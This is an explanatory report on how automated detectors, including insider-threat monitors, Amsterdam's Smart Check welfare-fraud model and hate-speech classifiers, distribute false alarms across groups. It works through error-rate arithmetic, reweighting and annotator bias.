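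Most researchers have no real logs and use the CERT dataset, which Carnegie Mellon University created. A popular version simulates 17 months of activity by 1,000 employees, 70 of them malicious, according to *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025). The harmless activity comes from random sampling, and Kantchelian and colleagues argue that it is much more predictable than work in a real company, so tests on it probably understate false alarms. Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge-IT*, cites a comparison in which existing detectors had an average F1 score of 0.99 on CERT but 0.83 on a more varied simulation. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of offenders caught, and its maximum is 1.

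Synthetic data is even less suited to measuring disparities. A simulated employee has no relatives abroad and no disability unless a programmer adds them, so a gap between two groups would mostly reflect the programmer's assumptions. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025), which describes a detector tested on CERT, says the data may not capture the full diversity of a real organisation. It recommends regular audits to ensure fair treatment of all employee groups.

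Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, also uses CERT and provides the most direct measurement of whether a score depends on the person as well as the behaviour. Angdembay trained a language model on written records of harmless employees' days. The detector scores a new day by how badly the model predicts its text. Each record contains a profile, with the employee's place in the organisation and simulated personality scores, followed by the day's activity. The table gives the chance that a day of wrongdoing scores higher than a normal day, where guessing would give 50%.

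| Part of the record that counts towards the score | Compared with any employee's normal days | Compared with the same insider's normal days |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 68% |
| Profile only | 46% | 52% |
| Activity only | 84% | 85% |

The employee's profile contributed to the score, although it carried almost no information about wrongdoing. Leaving it out of the score improved the ranking of days for 58 of the 70 insiders, but identity could still affect the result because the model read the profile before predicting the activity. When Angdembay replaced one employee's profile with another's, the same activity became harder to predict for the trained model, but not for the original model, which had not been trained on the simulated workforce. Training had led the detector to predict different behaviour for different employees, so identical activity could look more unusual in one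 person's record than in another's.

Some of this dependence is legitimate, since payroll clerks normally open payroll files. Angdembay says that the results do not demonstrate unfairness to any demographic group. They do show one way such unfairness could arise, and an employer could test for it with the same kind of profile swap.

### Two language models in the same simulated company

An employer can also give its logs to a general-purpose language model, without training it on the company's own data, and ask it who looks suspicious. What counts as normal then depends on the prompt and on what the model learned earlier. Flynt tested this approach with ten models on a simulated company. A conventional program determines every event over 51 days, and language models write only the wording of messages, so Flynt knows exactly who did what. The main results concern two wrongdoers. Tasha, who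 is disgruntled, reads other departments' records and logs in at odd hours. Jax copies company files, compresses them and moves them out over several days.

Each model first reads records from before any wrongdoing and flags employees who seem anomalous, so every flag at this stage is a false positive. It then searches the later records one week at a time for people with at least two warning signs and gives a verdict on each.

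| Result | DeepSeek v3.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless employees flagged before any wrongdoing | 1 of 48 (2.1%) | 39 of 48 (81.3%) |
| People picked out for a verdict | 3 | 41 |
| Wrongdoers found | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Harmless people accused in the verdict | 1 | 1 |
| F1 score of the verdicts | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The verdict scores are equal because F1 doesn't count harmless people whom the model investigates and then clears. But the two models would affect staff very differently, since Llama would investigate most of the company.

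Both models had the same records and instructions, so the difference must come from the models. An employer that switched models would change what counts as normal for its whole workforce without changing any policy. Flynt does not establish which part of Llama's training is responsible. The high rate may not reflect a narrow view of normal behaviour, because the models are asked in the first stage to identify anomalous employees when there are none, and some models may tend to name someone rather than answer that there is nobody.

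Changing the prompt had much less effect in the models where Flynt tried it. Two rewordings of the instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the number of harmless employees flagged from one to two at most. All the results come from one small simulated company, and Flynt ran most of the models only once. Still, a gap of 38 people out of 48 is too large to dismiss as noise. Models also differed in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), where GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 both found all four threats among 381 ordinary log entries, but GPT-4o raised considerably more false alarms.

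Chris, the victim of a phone scam, was the harmless person whom both DeepSeek and Llama accused. Seventeen minutes after Jax called him, somebody logged into his account from an unfamiliar computer on a home internet connection, while Chris was working as usual on his own devices. Eight of the ten models rated him suspicious or a likely threat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited his normal logins from the same day and still rated him suspicious. Only Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 compared the strange login with his usual habits and concluded that somebody else had used his account.

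Flynt recommends that detectors keep a separate baseline for each person. This could also help employees who are unusual but consistent, since someone who always works at night would match their own baseline. It would do little for new employees, who have no history, and the detector could miss a person who has been stealing from the start.

### Whether a learned baseline removes prejudice

A detector that learned what is normal from people who work nine to five in one country could flag an employee who works unusual hours under a flexible agreement, or one who logs in from abroad on business, without any rule against either. TechRadar's *How bias can undermine insider threat monitoring*, by Chris Denbigh-White, chief security officer of the monitoring company Next DLP, gives both as examples of unfair flags and attributes the first to systems that somebody has programmed to treat odd hours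 as suspicious. Some vendors present a learned baseline as a cure for bias, and Denbigh-White writes that modern tools minimise bias by learning what is normal and highlighting deviations without revealing who the user is.

The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an American trade association, is less optimistic. Its *Strategies for Addressing Bias in Insider Threat Programs* (2022) agrees that well-implemented models can reduce the inconsistency of human judgement. It also recommends hiding employees' identities until analysts have decided whether to assess an alert. That would stop an analyst from acting on a dislike of somebody's name or nationality, but it would not change whom the detector flags.

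INSA argues that much of the trouble starts with the choice of data. A programme that tracks travel to "countries of concern" can flag employees of certain ethnicities who are visiting relatives. Arrest records bring in racial disparities from policing. Labels can also be wrong, as when someone records sexual harassment as a personality conflict, and a model trained on them will repeat the mistake. In INSA's starkest example, which predates machine learning, the United States government treated homosexuality as a security risk from the 1940s until 1995, although nobody ever found a link between sexual orientation and espionage.

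INSA also warns against reusing a model on a different population or for a different threat. Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, found this problem with a classifier that flags suspicious emails. They trained it on messages from Enron, the failed energy company, and it did not transfer to emails about running buildings and equipment, which include legitimate requests for remote access and urgent maintenance. Further training on these emails raised its F1 score to 0.974, but they were synthetic and followed templates, which probably made them easier to learn than real ones.

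These accounts identify plausible ways for bias to enter, but they cannot show how common or serious it is because INSA gives no flag rates for any group. The vendor gives no figures to support its claim either.

Newer tools also judge whether people's moods are normal. INSA's *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025) describes software that reads employees' messages for signs of anger or disengagement, as possible precursors of sabotage. It warns that models may reinforce existing biases and recommends that human analysts make the decisions. An employee who writes bluntly or in a second language might score as disengaged, though there seems to be no public evidence on whether this happens.

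### Legal limits on workplace monitoring

The law restricts how employers monitor staff more clearly than it restricts whom their detectors flag. In *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management*, Gelman, Hastings and colleagues (2026) describe American law as a patchwork with large gaps. Connecticut, Delaware and New York require employers to notify staff of electronic monitoring. A Maine law enacted in 2026 also requires them to state why they monitor staff and to disclose the monitoring in job interviews. Illinois bars employers from demanding access to personal online accounts.

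European regulators have imposed large fines for excessive monitoring of employees. A German regulator fined the clothing chain H&M about €35 million after managers in Nuremberg kept records of employees' health and family problems. France fined Amazon's warehouse business €32 million for using handheld scanners to track workers. Both cases show that a legitimate business purpose does not justify unlimited data collection, though neither involved an insider-threat detector.

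Federal laws against discrimination by race, sex, religion, age, disability, pregnancy or genetic information may also apply when an employer relies on automated decisions. INSA warns that an employer could be liable for an algorithm that discriminates unintentionally. To bring such a case, an employee would need some evidence that the detector treats one group worse. The notice laws, as Gelman and colleagues describe them, require employers to tell employees about monitoring but not to publish error rates.

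Gelman and colleagues advise employers to use only work-related indicators and to exclude personality traits, private activities and protected characteristics such as ethnicity. That would rule out the personality scores in CERT's simulated profiles. By contrast, INSA's 2022 paper recommends that employers combine computer logs with personnel, financial and behavioural records to avoid missing threats that leave no technical trace.

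Leaving out protected characteristics does little to hide them from a detector, and it makes disparities harder to check. To compare false positive rates between ethnic groups, an employer must know which employees belong to each group, so it would have to hold that information separately and use it only for audits.

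## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model before and after reweighting

Amsterdam's city government built a model called Smart Check to decide which applications for welfare benefits needed an investigation. The city measured how often the model wrongly flagged applicants by nationality and sex, while few employers can give such figures for the detectors they use on staff. It tried to remove a gap between groups, tested the result on real applications in 2023 and then gave up the project. It also shared the code with journalists. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* presents the newsroom's investigation with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law kept the city from releasing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests, and officials ran them and sent back the totals.

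### Two earlier Dutch systems

Amsterdam's officials had reason to be careful after the Dutch childcare benefit scandal. In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities introduced a system for scoring benefit claims that gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch nationality, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms*. A civil servant had to review each flagged claim but wasn't told why its score was high. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and that the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amnesty, which campaigns for a ban on nationality data in such systems, treats the algorithm as central to the scandal. Lighthouse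 Reports describes it as one of several ways officials chose parents to investigate and says the extent of its role is unclear.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank everyone on welfare in the city, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people in an average year. The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It learned from past investigations labelled "fraud" or "no fraud", and the fraud label also covered honest mistakes. By the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than picking people at random.

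Lighthouse Reports tested how gender affected the scores from Rotterdam's model by making one copy of the training data in which everybody was a man and another in which everybody was a woman, then comparing the results. In tests of this kind, the model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people and people who spoke poor Dutch. The city did not release outcomes for each group, so it is unclear from the tests whose flags were wrong. Rotterdam had put the model on hold in mid-2021, before the journalists published their findings in 2023.

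### How Smart Check scored an application

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. This may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures that Harry Bodaar, a welfare adviser to the city, gave the reporters. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first decision. The city hoped to carry out fewer investigations, with a larger share finding a real problem, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

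The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that can stand in for them. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see what raised or lowered a score. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

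The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population, according to Lighthouse Reports. The model had little chance to learn what an ordinary application looks like, because the training data covered only people who had already aroused suspicion, and caseworkers had approved most ordinary applications without an investigation. The label also reflected what staff thought worth pursuing, which is a looser standard than fraud, and the city admitted that it was open to subjective interpretation.

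### The first model's errors

Lighthouse Reports gives the first four rows of this table for the original model. The last two follow from them by arithmetic. For example, the model wrongly flagged 13.70% of all Dutch applicants and 25.86% of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that about 53% of Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, so 47% did.

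| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Base rate | 47% | 60% |
| Miss rate | 56% | 41% |

Among applicants with nothing to investigate, the model was 1.7 times as likely to flag a non-Dutch applicant as a Dutch one. But the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong, was higher for Dutch applicants. The model flagged 53 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, about 18 of them wrongly, and 35 of every 100 Dutch applicants, about 14 of them wrongly. Wrong flags were a smaller share of the non-Dutch group's total because more of its members were labeled worth investigating.

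Lighthouse Reports does not specify which of the city's datasets these figures describe. The base rates are around half, so the figures probably cover people whom caseworkers had already picked out, and may be a poor guide to the model's errors among all applicants. If the Dutch error rates held in a population where 7% of people deserved an investigation, about 89% of the flags would be wrong.

The city judged fairness by the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it considered a measure of efficiency that neglected the effect on vulnerable groups. The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff re-examine the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch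 citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

### The caseworkers' own errors

The city checked its caseworkers in the same way, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others.

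This result can arise from the choice of whom to investigate, though it is surprising if one expects a model simply to copy the prejudices in its training data. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whom the city consulted, warned of such "historic biases". Suppose that 70 of 1,000 Dutch applicants and 70 of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants deserve an investigation. Caseworkers correctly refer 47 people from each group, but wrongly refer 53 Dutch and 31 non-Dutch applicants. In the records, 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch cases were worth investigating. A model trained on those records would learn to treat features common among non-Dutch applicants as signs of trouble, although the same share of each group deserves an investigation.

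The invented numbers reproduce the base rates in the table, and the pattern fits the caseworkers' known errors. Nobody has established that this happened in Amsterdam, and a real difference between the groups would also fit the base rates.

### How reweighting works

The city tried to correct the gap by reweighting, which leaves every record as it is but changes how much each one counts in training. The standard formula, which Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, set out, gives each combination of group and label its own weight:

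weight = (group's share of all records × label's share of all records) ÷ share of records with both

The numerator is the expected share if group and label were unrelated. Suppose a city has 1,000 past investigations, 600 of people with a Western nationality and 400 of people with a non-Western one.

| Past investigations | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 300 | 1.12 | 336 |
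| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 0.88 | 264 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 260 | 0.86 | 224 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 140 | 1.26 | 176 |

Before weighting, 50% of the Western cases and 65% of the non-Western cases are worth investigating. Afterwards, 56% of both groups are. During training, a mistake on a record with a weight of 1.26 counts 1.26 times as much as an ordinary mistake, which makes the model less likely to learn to treat typically non-Western features as suspicious. Amsterdam adjusted the weights of the same four combinations in the same directions. It adjusted only for nationality and did not try to correct the gap between men and women.

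Smart Check did not receive an applicant's nationality, so the weights could affect scores only through its 15 features. If many non-Western applicants have had several addresses, for instance, the number of addresses may count for less in the reweighted model, which would also lower the scores of Dutch applicants who move often. Other people's scores may rise as the model relies more on other features. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than people without children, and that reweighting widened the gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that the model might still be unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

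Reweighting worked on the test data by the city's chosen measure. The reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants largely disappeared. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public listing of government algorithms, says that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

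Ionescu and colleagues' simulations show that overall accuracy can hide a rise in one group's miss rate. In one set of 3,000 simulated datasets, the base rate was 13.5% in a minority and 10% in the majority. Reweighting reduced the minority's flag rate from 12.6% to 11.1% and raised the majority's from 8.5% to 9.0%. The minority's miss rate rose from 31% to 37%, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The weights move each group towards the overall base rate, which is closer to the larger group's, so the smaller group moves further.

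Ionescu and colleagues were thinking of medicine, where a missed patient goes without care. In welfare investigations, the same shift would spare some members of the minority and put more of the majority under suspicion. The shift can also go too far, as it did with a decision tree model, where the two groups' miss rates were almost equal before reweighting and differed by 4.3 percentage points afterwards. All the simulated models were given each person's group, and Ionescu and colleagues note that the effects may be less predictable when a model lacks this information, as in Amsterdam.

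### The 2023 pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model in the spring and summer of 2023. The pilot lasted from April to July according to the register, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. An investigator first checked whether each flagged application deserved attention, and this time the applicants could face consequences.

The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers' had been. Accounts differ on how directly the model and the caseworkers could be compared. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had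 no human decisions on the same applications.

The project's staff wanted about another year of tests, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later explained that a model with "enormous bias" would have been very hard to justify. The city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

The decision returned the work to caseworkers whose errors, according to the city's analysis, fell more heavily on the same two groups. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this difficult to accept because the concerns about Smart Check also apply to people. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates that had opposed the model from the start, objected that such an experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about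 3% of applications were fraudulent. It did not dispute that the old process discriminated.

### Why the errors may have changed direction

The excess of flags is the easier result to explain. Half or more of the training cases were worth investigating, so the model started from even odds or higher. A score of 0.56 means odds of about 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of real applications deserve an investigation, the starting odds are about 0.075 to 1, and the same evidence gives about a 9% chance that an application deserves one. This estimate assumes that the caseworkers' 7% is correct and that each feature is equally informative in both populations. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was probably too low and that raising it would have been an easy fix. But a low threshold alone does not explain why the false alarms moved from one group to another.

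The correction for nationality may have been too strong. If the gap in the training data came partly from how caseworkers chose whom to investigate, as in the invented example above, the gap would be smaller or absent among all incoming applicants. Weights large enough to cancel it in the old records would then push the model too far the other way. This could explain the reversal by nationality, but it fits the reversal by sex less well, because the city had not reweighted by sex and men were still at a disadvantage on the earlier test data after reweighting.

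The applicants may have changed. The earlier test covered applications made during the pandemic, and those in the pilot arrived more than a year later. Such a distribution shift could affect the results for both nationality and sex. Because the label was subjective, a change in the staff who checked the flags, or in how strictly they judged them, could also affect both results.

The gap could also be due to chance, because 1,600 applications is a small number to divide into groups. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the men and 146 of the women, or 22% more women. If men and women were equally likely to be wrongly flagged, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about 8% of the time. Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for the real gap.

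These explanations could all be true, and the evidence does not show how much each contributed. The journalists obtained totals for the model before and after reweighting, and from the training data, the earlier test and the pilot, but still found the reversal hard to explain. The city could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets. When it reran the reweighted model, the figures differed somewhat from those in its bias report.

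### Which error rates can be equal at once

The disagreement between the false positive rate and the false discovery rate is partly a matter of arithmetic. For any group with base rate *p*,

false positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [FDR ÷ (1 − FDR)] × (1 − miss rate)

where FDR is the false discovery rate. This follows from the definitions. One can write the false positive rate as harmful people per harmless person, times false flags per correct flag, times correct flags per harmful person, since the numbers of harmful people and of correct flags cancel. Here "harmful" means worth investigating. For Dutch applicants the three factors are 0.888, 0.656 and 0.444, and their product is 0.259, in agreement with the reported 25.86%. (The base rate and miss rate came from the same published figures, so this checks the formula and not the data.)

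For non-Dutch applicants the first factor is 1.482, which is 1.67 times the Dutch value. If the two groups had the same false discovery rate and the same miss rate, the non-Dutch false positive rate would have to be 1.67 times the Dutch one. The actual ratio was 1.70. When base rates differ, a detector that raises any false alarms can equalise two of these three rates but not all three.

The city's own measure has the same problem. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.70% of all applicants in each group, the false positive rates would have been 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for the others, because applicants with nothing to investigate made up 53% of the Dutch group but only 40% of the other. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have been about a third more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one.

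Lighthouse Reports goes further, writing that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another". The theorem does not support this, because it rules out perfect equality on all three rates but does not prevent all the gaps from shrinking together. The next table compares the first model with two invented detectors at the same two base rates. Each cell gives the Dutch figure, then the non-Dutch one.

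| Measure | First model | Dutch error rates applied to both groups | More accurate detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 25.9%, 43.9% | 25.9%, 25.9% | 10.0%, 10.0% |
| Miss rate | 55.6%, 40.8% | 55.6%, 55.6% | 30.0%, 30.0% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6%, 33.3% | 39.6%, 28.2% | 13.9%, 8.8% |
| Flag rate | 34.6%, 53.0% | 34.6%, 36.9% | 38.2%, 45.8% |

Applying the Dutch error rates to everyone closes two gaps and nearly closes a third, but it widens the gap in false discovery rates from 6 percentage points to 11. Reweighting in Amsterdam similarly narrowed the gap in false positive rates and substantially widened the one in false discovery rates. The more accurate detector narrows all four gaps. An organisation that can improve its detector, perhaps with better features or more representative records, may therefore face a smaller trade-off between these gaps than one that can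 only shift errors between groups.

The theorem also requires base rates that really differ between groups, and Amsterdam's come from its own staff's judgements about people they had mostly chosen themselves. In the invented example with 70 deserving cases in each group, a conflict between fairness measures appears in the records but does not exist among all applicants. Investigating a random sample of applications would help to show whether a city's base rates really differ.

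### Britain's test of a model for Universal Credit

In November 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing an AI model to select claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, for staff to review. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the department says people will make all the decisions, and that researchers are concerned some claimants could be at a disadvantage. Staff had already reviewed more than a million claims by March 2025 (DWP, *Targeted Case Review Management Information*, 2025), and Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson expect the reviews to reach millions of claimants in the coming years (*Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, 2026).

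The department's internal analysis from February 2024 examined an earlier model, which screened requests for advance payments from new claimants. It found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model referred and in the outcomes, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department's later assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, weighed the statistical results against the scale of fraud and the safeguards for claimants, in a year when the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. The IMA, a British body that monitors citizens' rights, also looked into possible discrimination by nationality, and its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) lists the case as closed with no further action.

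In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, and what the referral and outcome rates were for each protected characteristic. The department replied that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates for any group (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This does not rule out a model that selects claims for staff to review.

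## Annotators' norms in hate-speech detectors

Hate-speech detectors often learn from the opinions of crowd workers paid to label posts online, much as Amsterdam's fraud model learned from city staff's opinions about which cases were worth pursuing. These workers seldom know who wrote a post, and they may not share the writer's dialect or sense of what is rude.

### How votes become a detector

A developer collects posts, sometimes by searching for slurs and insults. Several raters read each post and choose a label such as "hateful", "offensive" or "normal". If they disagree, the developer usually keeps the majority's label. The developer then trains a model to predict the labels from the text, with no record of who the raters were or how close each vote was.

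Close votes are common. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts with three raters each. The raters disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. A classifier trained on the majority labels reached 80% accuracy on test posts where the raters had agreed and 58% where they had disagreed. It was also overconfident. On posts that had split the raters between "hateful" and "offensive", its average confidence in its wrong answers was 71%.

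Most of these splits seem to come from raters applying different standards to the same evidence, rather than from carelessness. HateXplain's raters highlighted the words that led to their choice. In 58% of the pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, at least half of the words highlighted by either rater were highlighted by both.

Majority voting also reduces the influence of any group with few raters. Suppose one rater in five knows a dialect, and a developer randomly assigns three raters to each post. Raters who know the dialect will be the majority on only about 10% of posts. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that people who do not speak African American English are over-represented on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowd-work site. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labelling, describes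 majority voting as one of the main points where demographic discrimination occurs.

If most raters mistake a friendly greeting for an insult, a model trained on their labels will learn to flag the greeting. According to *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020), a model can also learn a false link between dialect and abuse even when the labels are perfect. This could happen if a developer found most of the dialect posts by searching for insults, so that the model rarely saw the dialect in ordinary conversation.

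### Tweets in African American English

African American English is a set of dialects common among Black Americans, though not limited to them. In one example from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector from Google's Jigsaw unit, gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of these dialects understand both as harmless.

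Sap and colleagues used two existing sets of tweets, one of about 25,000 with at least three raters per tweet and one of about 100,000 with five. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using a model built on census data and 60 million tweets with known locations. The more a tweet looked like African American English, the more likely raters were to label it "offensive" in the first set (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the second (0.35). The researchers then trained a classifier on each set.

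| Classifier's error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First set: wrongly called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second set: wrongly called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| First set: offensive or hateful, but called neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |

The first two rows are close to false positive rates, but they also include tweets that raters put in another bad category, such as hate speech. The last row is a miss rate, and it shows that the first classifier was more lenient towards white-aligned English. Overall accuracy would have hidden these differences. On the first set, it was higher for African American English (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%), probably because raters called so many of the African American English tweets offensive that the classifier usually matched their ratings by predicting that label.

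The raters' labels count as the truth in these rates. If raters mislabeled a harmless tweet as offensive and the classifier agreed, the flag counts as correct. The table therefore measures the errors that the classifiers added to those of the raters.

Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on 56 million other tweets. The first classifier gave tweets in African American English an average 39% probability of being offensive, compared with 19% for tweets in white-aligned English. Nobody had labelled these tweets, so this is like comparing flag rates, and it shows bias only if tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average, an assumption the researchers state. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports disparities in the same direction for classifiers trained on five sets of Twitter data.

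Sap and colleagues then ran an experiment in which new raters judged 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text. A second also saw the tweet's estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the writer's race, and a third was told to consider the writer's likely race directly. For tweets in African American English, raters said that a tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of answers in the first group, 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third. Raters in the third group were also less likely to find the tweets offensive themselves (18.0%, against 26.9% in the first).

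The raters' labels thus depended on what they knew about the writer as well as on the words. The experiment does not show that the lower figures are more accurate. Three-quarters of the raters were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

### What raters believe

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, looked for the beliefs behind annotators' ratings. They had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes, and had 173 others rate 571 posts.

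The strongest results concerned posts hostile to Black people. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less racist, with a correlation of -0.57. Raters who saw hate speech as more harmful rated them as more racist (0.53), and conservatives rated them as less racist than liberals did (-0.44).

For posts in African American English, the pattern reversed but was much weaker. In the first study, raters' racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with calling these posts racist. In the second study, conservatives rated them as more offensive and more racist. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found these posts. Recruiting more Black raters might therefore change the labels less than expected, though only 13% of the raters in the first study were Black.

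A detector can inherit these attitudes. Perspective's scores for dialect posts were closer to the racism ratings of people who believed there is one correct way to use English than to those of people who did not. Its scores for anti-Black posts were also closer to the ratings of people with more racist beliefs, but that difference was not quite statistically significant. The researchers describe this part of the work as a pilot.

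### Results with newer models

Google is retiring Perspective, and platforms are turning to language models that apply a written policy. These models do not need crowdsourced labels for each kind of post, but they were trained on a great deal of human writing in which people judge one another's speech.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 20 messages in both standard American English and African American English, keeping the content the same, and asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, whether each was toxic. Eighteen models called the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. All 19 also judged those versions angrier. Twenty constructed messages are a small sample, and real posts may mix dialects more, but because the content was the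 same, the gap can't be explained by one group saying worse things.

Other errors, such as treating words for groups as signs of hate, have become less common. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they often made this error with words such as "black". Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, found little of it in four language models they tested in September 2026 with 421 sentence templates, changing only the group mentioned. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences) above 95%. The remaining gaps in false alarms came mostly from reclaimed slurs, insults that members of the targeted group now use among themselves.

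In the same test, Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identical statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 made this mistake on 30 templates. For 22 of them, it described the statement about women as personal dislike or as not targeting a group, but identified the same words as an attack on a group when they were about someone else. Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

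Hate-speech detectors still struggle most with reclaimed slurs. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the affected groups had rated each use as reclaimed or derogatory. The study measured the systems' agreement with these ratings using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The systems scored between -0.10 and 0.30 overall, and none exceeded 0.04 on the n-word without further guidance. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use, but its developers built it to judge conversations with chatbots, so this was hardly a fair test of it.

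Chance and Chang then gave explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the systems that could accept them. This helped four systems and made two worse. ShieldGemma, one of the four that improved, became more lenient towards derogatory uses as well as reclaimed ones. The general-purpose models in this test, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are older than those Wang and Song used, and newer ones may do better.

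### The same sentences judged by four groups

Dialect and slurs make it hard to separate a difference in values from a misunderstanding. Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer (2026), in *The Relevance of Value Systems for Offensive Language Detection*, avoided this problem by using plain sentences with no insults. They chose 212 controversial topics, including abortion, guns and fast fashion, and wrote 12 sentences about each. In six, a person favours the topic, for example by practising it or encouraging others to take part. In the other six, the person rejects it, for example by disapproving or preventing others from taking part.

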